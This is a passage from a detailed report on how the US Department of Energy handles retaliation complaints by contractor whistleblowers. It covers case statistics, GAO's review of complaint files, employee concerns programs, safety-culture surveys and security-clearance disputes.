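That makes 74 employees in eight years, including a few who used Section 4712 instead of Part 708. The average fell from about 13 a year in the first three years to 5 in the last three. The DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals' *Annual Report FY2021* (2022) called the reason for that year's drop unclear. The pandemic may explain part of it, since appeals over requests for government records also fell, from 48 to 16. But those appeals rose to 29 the next year, while whistleblower cases stayed low.

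These numbers are very small for a workforce the size of DOE's. In 2016, GAO found that six contractors at Hanford and Savannah River together employed more than 8,000 people. The decline could mean that contractors now retaliate less, that employees prefer to go to the inspector general or the Department of Labor, or that they no longer think a complaint is worth the trouble.

The count probably also leaves out complaints that a local DOE manager dismissed or the parties settled before they reached the office. GAO collected 87 Part 708 files from only ten sites for fiscal years 2009 to 2014, an average of 14.5 a year. That is slightly more than the office counted across all of DOE in any year from 2016 to 2023.

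The office reported taking an average of 36 days to process a whistleblower case in fiscal year 2020, down from 114 in 2017. That is probably the average for one stage of a complaint, because the office treats the investigation, the hearing and the appeal as separate cases. Curtis Hall, the Hanford technician, waited 715 days for a decision on his complaint.

### Who wins

Between May 2020 and March 2024, the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals listed ten Part 708 decisions about eight employees. Seven of the employees lost. Krisna Johnson's case ended in summary judgment (a ruling without a full hearing), probably in the contractor's favor. The list may be incomplete, but 28 employees had whistleblower cases before the office in fiscal years 2020 to 2023, so most of them probably settled, withdrew or otherwise dropped out.

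Mary Vanessa Black lost her complaint that the contractor UT-Battelle had fired her for telling senior DOE officials about its plans to change employees' health insurance. The office's director held that Part 708 did not protect her, because she had not reported a substantial violation of law, a serious danger, or fraud or mismanagement of the kind the rule covers. That ruling made it unnecessary to decide whether the company had fired her for speaking up.

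Lee Anne Champion missed the 90-day deadline by several weeks. She had anonymously reported the alleged retaliation to DOE's local employee concerns program months earlier, but the director ruled that this report was not a Part 708 complaint and that the program's investigation had not paused the deadline. An employee who has reported retaliation to that program could reasonably think she has complained to DOE, because Part 708 complaints generally go to the same office.

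Employees have done a little better since September 2025. Guobin Hu appealed the dismissal of his complaint about Brookhaven Science Associates. The DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals (OHA) issued *In the Matter of Guobin Hu* (2025) a week later and lists his appeal as granted. Andrei Seryi complained in March 2026 to the DOE office that oversees the Thomas Jefferson National Accelerator Facility in Virginia. He listed three disclosures but gave no details, according to OHA (2026), and the local office dismissed the complaint in April. OHA's *Summary of Decisions* (2026) records that he won his appeal on May 22. Neither ruling is a finding of retaliation, because this kind of appeal decides only whether the dismissal should stand.

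Addam Pack, a safety manager in Idaho, proved retaliation but did not get all the remedies he requested. He had asked DOE to make Kiewit appoint an outside "Culture Officer" and remove the people involved in the retaliation from safety jobs. The judge replied that remedies under Part 708 should make the employee whole, "no more and no less". Even a successful complaint may therefore do little for colleagues who still work for the same managers.

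In August 2026 the office ruled against Micheal Ramirez, a radiation control technician at Los Alamos. In January 2024, contamination had passed through a worker's protective clothing there, and a week later contamination reached another worker's hair and nasal cavity in the same room. Ramirez said he had told two managers that his supervisor's slow response to the first incident broke DOE's rules, and that a proper cleanup might have prevented the second. The managers did not remember him telling them this.

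Some complaints fail because the judge does not accept the employee's account of events. In the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals' *In the Matter of Micheal Daniel Ramirez* (2026), the judge believed a coworker and a worker who had been contaminated over Ramirez about how the first of two incidents happened. Ramirez had also joined a team that reviewed both incidents, and he did not criticize a supervisor's response during the fact-finding. Colleagues had complained about his behavior, including an alleged threat to throw people down the stairs, which he denied. The case took 445 days from complaint to decision.

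### GAO's review of 87 files

GAO's 2016 report is the most detailed outside study of Part 708 cases. GAO selected the ten DOE sites with the largest budgets in fiscal year 2013 that had evidence of at least one Part 708 complaint. It identified them from data for fiscal years 2012 and 2013, the only years with complete records. It then asked each site for every Part 708 file from fiscal years 2009 to 2014.

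GAO warned that the results do not apply to all DOE sites. It did not choose the sites at random, and large sites may handle complaints differently from small ones. The method also excluded sites where nobody had complained, whether because managers treated employees well or because employees were too afraid to file. GAO used the files to learn what made the program hard to use, not to calculate a success rate.

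One problem was that employees often lacked lawyers. GAO checked who had prepared the documents in a random sample of 30 complete files. In 22 cases, the employee did not appear to have a lawyer. Lawyers had submitted the contractor's response in 26, and DOE generally reimburses contractors for this cost. All ten contractors that GAO interviewed employed lawyers to manage Part 708 cases. The imbalance is large, although the sample is too small and selective to give a rate for all of DOE.

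Several of the files show how an employee without legal training could lose:

- One woman lost because her complaint was too vague, and the office thought the details she added on appeal did not fit her earlier testimony.
- One man wanted to wait for documents from the inspector general that he thought would support him. The office refused to give him more time and dismissed the case when he would not supply details of his disclosures and the alleged retaliation.
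- Several other employees filed after the 90-day deadline.

An employee who tries to fix a vague complaint by adding details can end up looking dishonest, which is troubling. A lawyer would probably have put those details in the original complaint.

In one case, an employee alleged that his employer had allowed changes to classified nuclear weapons drawings without a formal change order, which National Nuclear Security Administration rules require for any change to an approved drawing. The office rejected his appeal. It held that even if his facts were true, he could not plausibly claim that he reasonably believed he was revealing fraud, gross mismanagement or a substantial violation of a rule. DOE's inspector general later found that the contractor had done what he described, a practice that could let someone make unauthorized changes to a weapon's design.

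GAO thought the employee could perhaps have framed his argument better. That may be true, but the office's conclusion is still hard to understand. The change orders confirm that somebody has approved each change to a weapon, so skipping them would seem to be a substantial violation. The inspector general's finding showed that DOE can turn away an employee who is right about a serious problem, though it did not prove that the contractor had retaliated.

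Officials at the Office of Hearings and Appeals told GAO in April 2016 that they follow the regulation, their own earlier decisions, and rulings by the federal courts and the board that hears federal employees' cases. They said that, as neutral adjudicators, they could not disregard those authorities to help one side or achieve a policy goal, because doing so would violate due process.

The officials were right that a judge should not act as the employee's lawyer. A contractor also deserves a fair hearing, and some complaints against it will be unfounded. But DOE could help employees without having its judges take sides. Staff of its employee concerns program handle the paperwork for Part 708 complaints, but under DOE's guidance they are not expected to advise on legal remedies beyond mentioning that certain laws may apply. DOE could pay for an independent adviser to help employees write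 the first complaint, or give them a form with spaces for what they reported, to whom, and when. Either would have helped the woman with the vague complaint.

### Section 4712 cases

By May 2016, almost three years after Section 4712 took effect, GAO could find only one complaint under it at DOE, filed that March. The Office of Hearings and Appeals handled two Section 4712 cases in fiscal year 2020, none in 2021 and one in 2023. The office's figures understate how many employees complained, because a case reaches the office only after the inspector general has investigated and reported on it. A complaint that the inspector general rejects as frivolous would not appear.

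Employees have won at least two of these cases. One was the 2017 decision against the company running the Savannah River Site, which later led to a $320,000 fine. Another was the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals' *In the Matter of Stephen Christopher* (2026).

In October 2019, Christopher joined TFE, a subcontractor that managed records at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, DOE's underground nuclear waste repository in New Mexico. He soon reported that a colleague had been destroying records, although nobody could show that DOE had authorized it. In December he took the matter to the inspector general and the National Archives. He told his managers about this on January 8, 2020, and TFE put him on leave the next day. The company later fired both him and his supervisor, who had raised similar concerns.

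TFE's president said he had put Christopher on leave for sending a colleague demeaning emails. The office read the emails and did not find them demeaning. A DOE team that inspected the records program confirmed some of Christopher's concerns, finding that TFE had failed to send more than 5,000 permanent records to the National Archives.

The inspector general did not report until June 2026, more than six years after TFE fired the complainant. The law allows at most 360 days. The office then took 72 days to grant relief, although the law allows 30.

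Christopher could have sued once 210 days had passed without an order, but an employee without a lawyer might keep waiting for one. Waiting is risky because the two-year limit for suing may start when the 210 days run out.

The Secretary of Energy has delegated decisions on Section 4712 complaints to the director of the Office of Hearings and Appeals, who also decides Part 708 appeals. This at least keeps the decisions away from the managers who depend on the contractor's work.

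### Counting Section 211 cases

An overall success rate for Section 211 would be a poor guide to DOE sites, because the law also covers commercial power plants. The Department of Labor's index of rulings, *Whistleblower Decisions*, lists both kinds of case together. Two entries from the mid-1990s show other problems with a simple count.

In September 1995, an administrative law judge recommended dismissing a complaint by an employee named Varnadore against Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The judge had combined it with five other cases filed under the Clean Air Act, so one dispute had six case numbers. Counting by case number would therefore give six losses, though a single employee may have filed all six cases.

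The other entry involves an employee named Irick and an electric utility, the Arizona Public Service Company. On November 10, 1994, a judge refused to rule for the company without a hearing. Twenty days later, the judge recommended approving a settlement and dismissing the complaint. A table that sorted cases only into wins and dismissals would list this one as a dismissal, though Irick may have been pleased with the result. Several of the Hanford disputes also ended in settlements.

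### What a low success rate can show

Suppose 20 employees file complaints, and ten of them have strong evidence of retaliation. The contractors settle eight of the strong complaints because they expect to lose. Judges decide the other twelve correctly, so the two remaining strong complaints succeed and the ten weak ones fail. Employees win only 17 percent of the decided complaints, even though every employee with a strong complaint either settles or wins.

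Now suppose that twelve employees file, all with strong evidence, and the contractors settle with none of them. Ten lose because they have no lawyer and miss a deadline or describe their disclosures badly. The success rate is again 17 percent, but the system has failed most of the people it should protect. Readers of the published decisions cannot tell these two situations apart without also knowing about the settlements and the quality of the claims.

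A loss also does not establish that the employer behaved well. The employers of Black, Champion and Hall could have punished them for speaking up and still have won. Black lost because of what she had reported, Champion because of when she filed, and Hall because the judge thought his beliefs were unreasonable.

The effect of having a lawyer is also hard to measure. If employees with lawyers won more often, it would be partly because lawyers choose stronger cases. GAO's files are good evidence that legal help matters, but they cannot show how many of the 22 employees without lawyers would have won with one.

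The low number of complaints is probably more worrying than the low success rate, because a judge can correct a bad decision on appeal, but nobody reviews the case of an employee who decides not to file. An employee who sees that most complainants in recent decisions lost, and that a case can take two years, may sensibly keep quiet.

DOE has done little to find out how well the system works. Its inspector general began an investigation of the Part 708 program in 2006 but never issued a report. In 2016, officials told GAO that they tracked how quickly they processed cases and how well they wrote decisions, but had not assessed whether the program protected employees effectively. GAO recommended that DOE evaluate Part 708 and Section 4712. By March 2021, the Office of Hearings and Appeals had reviewed its own program, but DOE had not examined which contractors had declined the Section 4712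 clause or why, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

DOE could publish yearly totals of complaints filed, dismissed, settled and won, along with how many employees had lawyers, without naming anyone. It probably has much of the information it would need. In fiscal year 2020, the office helped build a database that tracks the issues in each Part 708 complaint, its status, and any attempt at mediation. DOE's enforcement office now has to review Section 211 complaints every quarter.

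## Whether employees feel able to raise concerns

Most safety concerns at DOE sites never become legal complaints. If a pipefitter reports a cracked valve and the foreman replaces it, for example, the pipefitter has no reason to file a complaint under Part 708. Surveys and the experience of employee concerns programs are therefore better evidence than complaints of whether people speak up at all. Between 2012 and 2015, this evidence showed that a sizable minority of contractor employees at several sites did not trust management to tolerate criticism. DOE has since rewritten some of its policies, but it has not measured the problem well enough to know whether it has improved.

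### How employee concerns programs work

Employees have several informal ways to raise a problem, including safety committees, open-door policies and the right to stop dangerous work. The main route outside the chain of command is an employee concerns program. DOE's program has managers at its field offices and takes concerns from contractor employees as well as DOE staff. Some contracts require the contractor to run its own program, and other contractors run one voluntarily.

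An employee can visit the program's office or call a hotline without giving a name. The program's manager decides whether to try to resolve the concern, send it to another office, or take no further action. Suppose a technician reports that somebody has switched off a ventilation alarm. The manager could ask a safety engineer to check it, and could tell more senior officials if nobody turned it back on. The technician would not need a lawyer or have to show that the danger was substantial. But if the company fired the technician in retaliation, the manager could not penalize the company or reinstate the technician.

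### Programs that answered to the wrong people

For its 2016 report, GAO interviewed staff of the concerns programs at ten contractors at Hanford, Los Alamos and Savannah River. Some programs belonged to the human resources office or the general counsel's office, which also plan layoffs and defend the company against retaliation claims. An employee who confided in such a program might be talking to the people who would later oppose her in a Part 708 case. Another program reported to a vice president responsible for engineering and quality assurance, who could have a conflict of interest if the concern was about engineering. The contractor moved that program twice during GAO's audit, but DOE's policies would have allowed the company to move it back.

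Managers and company lawyers also interfered with investigations. One program manager said the contractor's general counsel pressed her to change her conclusion after she confirmed an employee's allegation of safety violations. At Hanford's waste treatment plant, a program manager investigated, on management's behalf, an employee who had raised safety concerns about the plant. He told GAO he could not recall exactly why. He and his general counsel saw no conflict of interest because the employee worked for a different, affiliated company, but employees considering confiding in him would probably have seen one.

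An employee who distrusted the contractor's program could take a concern to DOE's program, but DOE sometimes sent it back to the contractor. At one site, DOE's manager transferred 14 percent of the concerns received in fiscal years 2009 to 2014 and referred 26 percent. The manager at another site rarely sent back more than one a year. The usual reason was that the contractor was better placed to investigate. That must often be true, since a contractor can probably fix a broken alarm faster than DOE can. But the company might then investigate a concern that the employee had taken to DOE to avoid it, perhaps with enough detail to work out who had complained. DOE's guidance did not require its managers to ask the employee before sending a concern back, or even to tell the employee.

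DOE was also supposed to evaluate the contractors' programs. The reviews GAO examined mostly covered resources, record-keeping, publicity and whether a hotline existed, and none reported the problems described above. One DOE program manager told GAO, "if I had a concern, I would not use it."

### Sandra Black

Sandra Black ran the employee concerns program at Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, the contractor that ran the Savannah River Site. She said at a press conference in July 2016 that one manager had pressed an investigator in her office to reverse a finding that favored an employee, and that another had demanded the name of the "rat" in a case. According to the Center for Public Integrity (2016), she said executives came to see her as "an employee advocate" and therefore a liability. The company fired her in 2015, and she alleged that it did so partly because she had spoken candidly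 to GAO's auditors about harassment and intimidation by senior staff.

The company denied "in the strongest possible terms" that it had fired Black for an improper reason. A spokeswoman said the dismissal had nothing to do with GAO and that the company disputed Black's version of events.

The 2017 Section 4712 decision that led to the $320,000 fine was almost certainly in Black's case. DOE ordered the company to reinstate and compensate an employee it had fired in 2015, and the violation notice described the same kinds of interference with the concerns program that Black had alleged. The timing was fortunate for the employee, because the company had accepted the Section 4712 clause only in October 2014.

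Black's program had a better record than most. Contractors had themselves reported three cases of retaliation to DOE, and at least two of these began with concerns that employees had brought to Black, whom Savannah River later fired, according to GAO. After she left, DOE's program at the site received many more complaints from the company's employees. Some said they no longer trusted the contractor's program, and one asked, "what do you think they will do to me?"

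At another site, a contractor used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain government records of an employee's dealings with DOE's concerns program. The company then warned its employees at an all-staff meeting not to take concerns to DOE, and far fewer did so afterward. Fear seems to have raised the number of concerns at Savannah River and lowered it at this site, so the number is a poor measure on its own, and managers should find out why it fell before treating the drop as an improvement.

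### DOE's policy on chilled work environments

DOE's Integrated Safety Management policy tells contractors to prevent a chilled work environment and warns that DOE will hold them accountable. But in 2016, neither the policy nor its guidance explained what counted as evidence of a chilled environment or what DOE would do about one.

Every DOE concerns manager whom GAO asked knew of a contractor that had created a chilled environment. Contracting officers generally passed evidence of such an environment back to the contractor without penalizing it. One officer said that DOE managed the contractor, not its employees, so DOE relied on the contractor to fix a retaliation problem until somebody sued.

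Another contracting officer said he had seen no evidence of a chilled environment at his site, but a contractor official there told GAO that he had seen one in some parts of the organization. In October 2015, a subcontractor at the same site told DOE's concerns program that pressure to meet unrealistic construction deadlines was putting schedule ahead of safety. A federal investigator agreed and sent the prime contractor a letter recommending changes. The day after the letter arrived, the subcontractor lost its contract. Other firms at the site could easily have concluded that this was retaliation, though the timing does not prove it. The subcontractor itself could not have used Part 708, which protects only employees.

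The NRC handles this problem differently at commercial nuclear plants. It tracks alleged retaliation even when nobody has proved it, because the belief that a colleague was punished can silence people whether or not it is true. If the NRC thinks employees are afraid to raise concerns, it sends the company a public letter asking for an assessment of the work environment and a plan to fix it. The letter also shows employees that the regulator is watching. DOE could do the same without a new law and at very little cost.

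### Good surveys and bad ones

After the Safety Board's 2011 report on Hanford's waste treatment plant, DOE checked whether other sites also had chilled work environments. In 2012 and 2013 its independent assessment office surveyed employees at four construction projects and at the Pantex weapons plant in Texas. Outside experts conducted and analyzed the surveys. Between 62 and 92 percent of employees responded, depending on the site.

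In the surveys, 60 percent of contractor employees who responded at the Idaho and Savannah River projects agreed that "management does not tolerate retaliation of any kind for raising concerns." The share was 65 percent at Pantex and 70 percent at the Y-12 weapons plant. At the Los Alamos project, it ranged from 65 to 78 percent across three contractors.

The Center for Public Integrity wrote that roughly a third of employees at four of the five sites disputed the statement. "Disputed" is probably too strong, because employees who did not agree may have been unsure. But employees who are unsure whether management would tolerate retaliation may also keep quiet, even though the Secretary of Energy had been promising "zero tolerance" of it since the 1990s.

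DOE offices and contractors at 12 sites also assessed themselves in 2013 and 2014, mostly with weaker methods. DOE's own reviewers found several faults:

- People with little experience of surveys had written many of them.
- Some questions were leading, and some asked about two things at once.
- Some employees had to log in on screens warning that their activity might be monitored.
- One organization thought a 25 percent response rate was good.
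- Several reports played down evidence of fear in their summaries, the part that senior managers were most likely to read.

The reviewers warned in February 2014 against drawing firm conclusions from this work. GAO criticized the Department of Energy's *Consolidated Report for Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Recommendation 2011-1* (2014), published three months later, for omitting that warning and describing the self-assessments as a source of "valuable insights".

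Separate surveys at Hanford and Savannah River had response rates as low as about 5 percent. In one Savannah River survey, 18 of 97 employees replied. Responses dropped off within hours, after an employee asked whether the electronic folder for completed surveys would protect anonymity. Even if all 18 had said they felt free to speak, the share of all 97 who felt that way could have been anywhere from 19 to 100 percent. The employees most afraid of retaliation are probably the least likely to answer, so a low response rate tends to make a workplace look more open than it is.

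A 2012 survey at Hanford had even more serious problems. DOE abandoned its first attempt because someone discovered that answers could be linked to names. During the second attempt, a contractor employee who had helped design the survey heard that some managers were pressing staff for favorable answers. The consultant running the survey then destroyed the written comments, possibly to protect the people who had made them, and gave DOE only a summary, which DOE officials said was not very useful.

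### Two readings of the waste treatment plant

The contractor at Hanford's waste treatment plant surveyed its employees almost every year. From 2012 to 2014, between 63 and 74 percent of respondents agreed that they could raise concerns or challenge people at any level "without fear of the consequences". The contractor considered this a good result. In June 2014, DOE's independent reviewers reported on a survey of their own, in which 72 to 80 percent of contractor employees thought management did not tolerate retaliation. The reviewers marked the subject as needing attention.

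The two surveys asked different questions, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, the contractor was satisfied with figures that were, if anything, lower than those that worried the reviewers, and DOE had not said what a good result would be.

The reviewers' interpretation was more sensible. Suppose 70 percent of employees feel able to speak and three employees notice the same hazard. If their attitudes are unrelated, the chance that all three are afraid is only about 3 percent. But people who notice the same hazard often work on the same crew for the same manager. If fear is concentrated in that crew, all three may keep quiet despite the reassuring plant-wide figure of 70 percent.

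The independent reviewers also mistakenly reversed the scoring of a question about retaliation between their 2014 and 2015 surveys. The 2014 survey asked, "Does management tolerate retaliation of any kind for raising concerns?" Employees answered on a scale from 1, "not at all", to 5, "to a great extent", so 1 was the best score. The 2015 survey kept the scale but replaced the question with the statement "Retaliation for raising concerns is not tolerated by management", which made 5 the best score. DOE officials said the change was inadvertent.

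The reviewers tried to make the two years comparable by reversing the 2014 scores, so that a 1 became a 5. This works only if employees understood both versions in the same way, and anyone who overlooked the "not" in 2015 would have given the opposite of the answer they intended. The reviewers urged great caution in interpreting any change. DOE had therefore lost a reliable comparison on a key question at the plant whose problems had prompted the surveys.

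### What DOE has checked since

GAO recommended that DOE have an independent third party regularly measure whether contractor employees were willing to raise concerns. DOE agreed, but said it would look at the subject in "select" assessments. DOE officials had told GAO that contractors were better placed to evaluate their own safety culture and would improve with practice.

Some sites did improve. In a review of Idaho National Laboratory, the Department of Energy (DOE, 2024) praised the contractor for surveying staff regularly since 2011 and learning from the results. But when DOE (2020) examined how well its sites were sustaining their safety culture, it found that the quality of their surveys varied widely. DOE then began a series of reviews of the surveys themselves, including *Independent Assessment of Safety Culture Survey Methods and Interpretation* (DOE, 2024), which covered Sandia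 National Laboratories.

The Department of Energy's *Independent Assessment of Safety Culture Survey Methods and Interpretation* (2023) reviewed Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, the company that had fired Black. It found that an average of only 34 percent of employees answered the company's short monthly surveys. The company sent the surveys to too few people, and the staff who wrote them had no training in survey design. Outside experts had last done a full assessment in 2018, although accepted practice is to repeat one every two or three years. Another was due in late 2023. DOE's local office had no framework for monitoring safety culture, and DOE had no specific requirements for how contractors should assess it.

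The reviewers also praised the active involvement of the company's president and the company's use of interviews and focus groups to understand its results. When senior executives promoted a separate survey on job satisfaction, 70 percent of employees responded, so the low response rate for the safety surveys was not inevitable.

The company also had a promising measure that did not depend on a survey. When something significant went wrong, its analysts could record a "time out not taken" if someone seemed to have suspected a problem beforehand but had not asked to stop work. This is close to a direct count of the times people should have spoken up and did not. It leaves out cases where nothing went wrong, and employees may not admit they suspected anything, but other sites could benefit from adopting it.

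These reviews assessed the quality of the contractors' methods. At Savannah River, DOE's team read about 150 documents and interviewed the people responsible for safety culture, but did not itself survey employees about whether they felt free to speak.

In its latest update on the recommendation, GAO cited 11 safety-related assessments that DOE conducted in fiscal year 2025. That number is misleading as a sign of progress on whether employees feel able to raise concerns. DOE's *Fiscal Year 2025 Year-End Report* (2025) lists 11 nuclear safety assessments, and only one, at Y-12 in December 2024, concerned safety-culture surveys. The others covered subjects such as fire protection, training and the prevention of accidental nuclear chain reactions.

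The Y-12 review was the last in the series. In December 2025, DOE promised to publish a report on the lessons learned "soon", and GAO's update still listed it as due in 2026. The assessment and enforcement organization responsible for this work lost 29 federal employees to resignation and retirement in fiscal year 2025. That organization reported extensive weaknesses across DOE in how contractors involve workers in identifying problems.

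### Whether closing a recommendation means the workplace changed

By May 2026, GAO had closed five of its six recommendations from 2016, four of them as implemented.

| Recommendation to DOE | Status in May 2026 | What DOE did |
|---|---|---|
| Independently measure employees' willingness to raise concerns | Open, partially addressed | Reviewed contractors' survey methods; lessons-learned report due in 2026 |
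| Protect the independence of concerns programs and clarify when DOE can send concerns back | Closed, implemented | Issued a new order in 2019 and wrote an internal checklist |
| Evaluate the Section 4712 pilot program and compare it with Part 708 | Closed, not implemented | Reviewed Part 708, but not which contractors refused the Section 4712 clause or why |
| Make retaliation over nuclear safety punishable | Closed, implemented | Amended its enforcement rules in 2017 |
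| Collect information about proven retaliation | Closed, implemented | Required quarterly checks of Department of Labor complaints and court decisions |
| Define a chilled work environment and the consequences for contractors | Closed, implemented | Revised its safety policy in 2018 |

GAO had earlier found two of these measures inadequate. Senator Grassley's office (2024) quoted GAO's assessments in a letter asking the Secretary of Energy why three recommendations were still open after almost eight years. In 2023, GAO said that the 2018 policy "does not define the appropriate steps" for holding contractors accountable for a chilled environment. GAO later closed the recommendation, citing the same revision and concluding that the policy did "broadly define" those steps. They include measuring performance, reviewing incident reports, and using contract clauses and existing enforcement powers.

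It is unclear what changed, because DOE already had most of those powers in 2016, when contracting officers were passing evidence of fear back to the contractors. GAO had asked DOE to clarify what counts as evidence of a chilled environment, but GAO's reasons for closing the recommendation include no such definition. Without one, a contracting officer would still have no specific signs to check for before saying he had seen no evidence.

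The case for closing the recommendation on concerns programs is stronger. In 2023, GAO objected that the 2019 order did not address the independence of contractors' programs and had no specific criteria for judging them. DOE supplied more information in 2023 and 2024. The order explains when DOE can send a concern to the contractor and how the employee will be notified. Contractors' programs must report every six months. DOE staff have a checklist for confirming that a program is separate from human resources, the legal department and line management.

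These improvements address much of what Black described. But DOE still does not dictate where a contractor puts its program, so the protection depends on DOE staff using the checklist and objecting when a program fails it. In 2016, DOE's reviewers had missed programs that reported to the general counsel.

GAO closed recommendations when it was satisfied with what DOE had done, which in these cases was mostly to write rules and procedures. The closures do not show that a technician at Savannah River is more willing to report a hazard than in 2015. The one recommendation that would have produced such evidence is still open. DOE could obtain some of this evidence by repeating its 2012 and 2013 surveys with the same wording and the same outside experts. Pantex would be a good place to start because its survey covered the whole plant.

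## Classified work and dissent by laboratory researchers

An employee whose evidence is classified can report it to fewer people, and if she tells the wrong person, she can lose both her legal claim and the clearance she needs to work. Congress created a separate program for such employees in 1999, but there is little sign that anyone has used it. James Doyle of Los Alamos and Shawn Carpenter of Sandia, the researchers in two prominent laboratory disputes, both used other routes. A jury awarded Carpenter millions of dollars, while DOE dismissed Doyle's first complaint without investigating it.

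### Reporting a problem that is secret

Part 708 does not cover a complaint if the employee improperly disclosed classified or other sensitive information while reporting the same facts. An employee can still report a problem involving classified information to someone entitled to hear it, which generally means someone who has the right clearance and needs the information for official work.

Not everyone on Part 708's list of recipients is entitled to receive classified information. The list includes every member of Congress, for example, but most members have no official need for the details of a warhead. Suppose a weapons engineer discovers that someone has altered the classified test results for a component. She can take the results to a cleared manager or to cleared staff in the inspector general's office. If she emails them to her senator, she breaks the security rules even though senators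 are on the list, and DOE would have to dismiss her complaint. Part 708's exclusion also covers "sensitive information", which the rule does not define, so a contractor might use it against an employee who revealed nothing classified.

Classified work can also make it hard to file a complaint, because the complaint has to describe what the employee reported. Dean Dennis, who handled computer security at a laboratory on Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, lost his job with a DOE contractor in June 2007. In his complaint, he said he had warned managers about security problems, but he left out the details because they were classified. The DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals' *Initial Agency Decision* (2009) explains that DOE would ordinarily dismiss a complaint this vague. The investigator instead let Dennis supply the details in person to someone with a clearance.

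This solution was sensible but slow. The office needed several months to arrange secure interviews and document storage, and the investigation took about ten months, compared with the 60 days in the current rule. Dennis described six disclosures, including tracking software of unknown origin on a classified computer. He lost in February 2009, 18 months after he filed.

### The program for defense work

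The 1999 law has a more suitable list of recipients. It was 50 U.S.C. 2702 until December 18, 2025, when Congress moved it to 10 U.S.C. 6242 with the same terms. According to the U.S. Code's *Whistleblower protection program*, it covers employees of DOE and its contractors who work on the department's defense activities. They can give classified information to:

- a member of the congressional committee with primary responsibility for overseeing the agency concerned
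- a member of that committee's staff who has the right clearance
- DOE's inspector general
- the FBI
- any other part of the government that the Secretary of Energy has authorized to receive it

The employee must reasonably believe that the information is "direct and specific evidence" of a violation of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a false statement to Congress on an important fact. The list does not include danger to health or safety. If nobody has broken a rule, an engineer who thinks a weapon component could fail dangerously would have to argue that managers were grossly negligent in ignoring the risk.

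The inspector general must advise employees on whom to tell and how to protect the information, and take steps to keep their identities secret. Employees are responsible for getting this advice before they make a disclosure. This requirement is reasonable for someone planning a report, but it could be a problem for an employee who calls the FBI in an emergency without getting advice first.

An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to the director of the Office of Hearings and Appeals, who investigates unless the complaint is frivolous. If the Secretary finds retaliation, the Secretary must order the contractor to remedy it and can sue a contractor that refuses. A court can then award compensatory and exemplary damages, which the hearings office cannot award under Part 708. But the law does not provide a hearing, set a deadline for a decision, or let the employee sue if the Secretary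 does nothing.

The director must report on these investigations to the armed services committees each year, so Congress should know how often employees use the program. Other evidence suggests they rarely do. The DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals' *Whistleblower Cases* lists 25 decisions from December 2015 to December 2020 and identifies none as a case under this law. This isn't conclusive, because the law calls for a report to the Secretary rather than a published ruling. Dennis, whose employer ran the Nevada Test Site, also used Part 708. The Department of Energy's guide to reporting safety concerns describes eight programs but not this one.

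Section 4712, the government-wide law for contractor employees, does not apply to intelligence agencies. It also does not cover disclosures by their contractors' employees about an agency's activities or about anything the employees discovered while working for the agency. DOE's intelligence office is one of these agencies, and several of the national laboratories do work for it. A laboratory analyst who finds waste in an intelligence project would therefore need to rely on another law, such as 50 U.S.C. 3234, which Congress extended to intelligence contractors' employees in 2018. That law does not offer a jury trial.

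### Losing a clearance

Anyone who works with nuclear weapons secrets needs a clearance, usually DOE's Q clearance. A weapons scientist who lost hers might keep her salary for a while but could not attend meetings, read her own reports or enter her office. Few other employers need her skills, and most of those that do would also require a clearance.

DOE's regulation 10 CFR Part 710 governs security clearances for contractor employees and federal staff. If DOE learns something that raises doubts about a person, it can suspend the clearance and must explain its concerns in a letter. The person has 20 days to request a hearing before an administrative judge at the Office of Hearings and Appeals, and the losing side can appeal within DOE. Any remaining doubt counts against the employee. Because the judge has to decide whether the employee is a security risk, an employee could prove that a manager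 raised the concern out of revenge and still lose.

Courts offer little help, mainly because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine base in Washington State, lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking. He asked the board that hears federal employees' appeals to review the denial. The Supreme Court held 5–3 that the board could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures but not whether it had made the right decision. The justices reasoned that granting a clearance requires predicting how someone will behave, and that the Constitution leaves such predictions to the executive branch unless Congress specifically provides otherwise.

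Egan was a federal employee, but the Tenth Circuit, which covers Los Alamos and Sandia, applied the same reasoning to a contractor in *Beattie v. Boeing Co.* (1994). The Air Force had let Boeing decide who could work unescorted on the presidential aircraft, and the court would not review Boeing's decision about one of its employees.

There is a good argument for this rule, since a judge who wrongly restores a spy's clearance could do enormous damage. But it also lets a dishonest manager punish a whistleblower with little risk that a court will examine the reasons. The D.C. Circuit tried to address this in *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012) by allowing an FBI official to pursue a claim that colleagues had knowingly given false information to the bureau's security staff, though an employee would find that difficult to prove.

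Employees can also allege that a referral to security staff was retaliation. Erik DeBenedictis, who worked at Sandia, complained that managers had improperly referred him to its security incident program over an allegation that he had export-controlled documents on his home computer. He reported the referral to a vice president as an abuse of authority. DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals denied his complaint in *In the matter of Erik DeBenedictis* (2020), and he lost his appeal that December.

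A 2012 presidential directive prohibited retaliation against whistleblowers through their security clearances, and Congress put a similar ban into 50 U.S.C. 3341(j) in 2014. Since 2018 the statute has also covered contractors' employees. An employee can appeal to the agency and then ask for an outside review by inspectors general, but cannot take the case to court.

The ban also applies only to agency officials with authority over clearances, whereas a DOE laboratory's own managers decide whether an employee's job still requires one. If they decide it doesn't, the clearance lapses without any finding against the employee, and Part 710 gives no right to a hearing. Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, told the Center for Public Integrity (2014) that agencies can use this as "a retaliatory tool" because the employee has no way to challenge it. Laboratories have a legitimate reason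 to reduce the number of people with access to secrets, but an employee who suspects retaliation could still file a Part 708 complaint, because losing access can change the terms of a job.

### James Doyle and the article on abolition

Doyle, one of Zaid's clients, was a political scientist who had worked on nuclear nonproliferation at Los Alamos since 1997. In his spare time he wrote an article for the London journal *Survival*, arguing that nuclear deterrence was a myth and that eliminating nuclear weapons would make the United States safer. President Obama had also called for a world without nuclear weapons, but Los Alamos designs them. Although Doyle was not required to submit private work for classification review, he submitted the article, and a reviewer cleared it on January 29, 2013.

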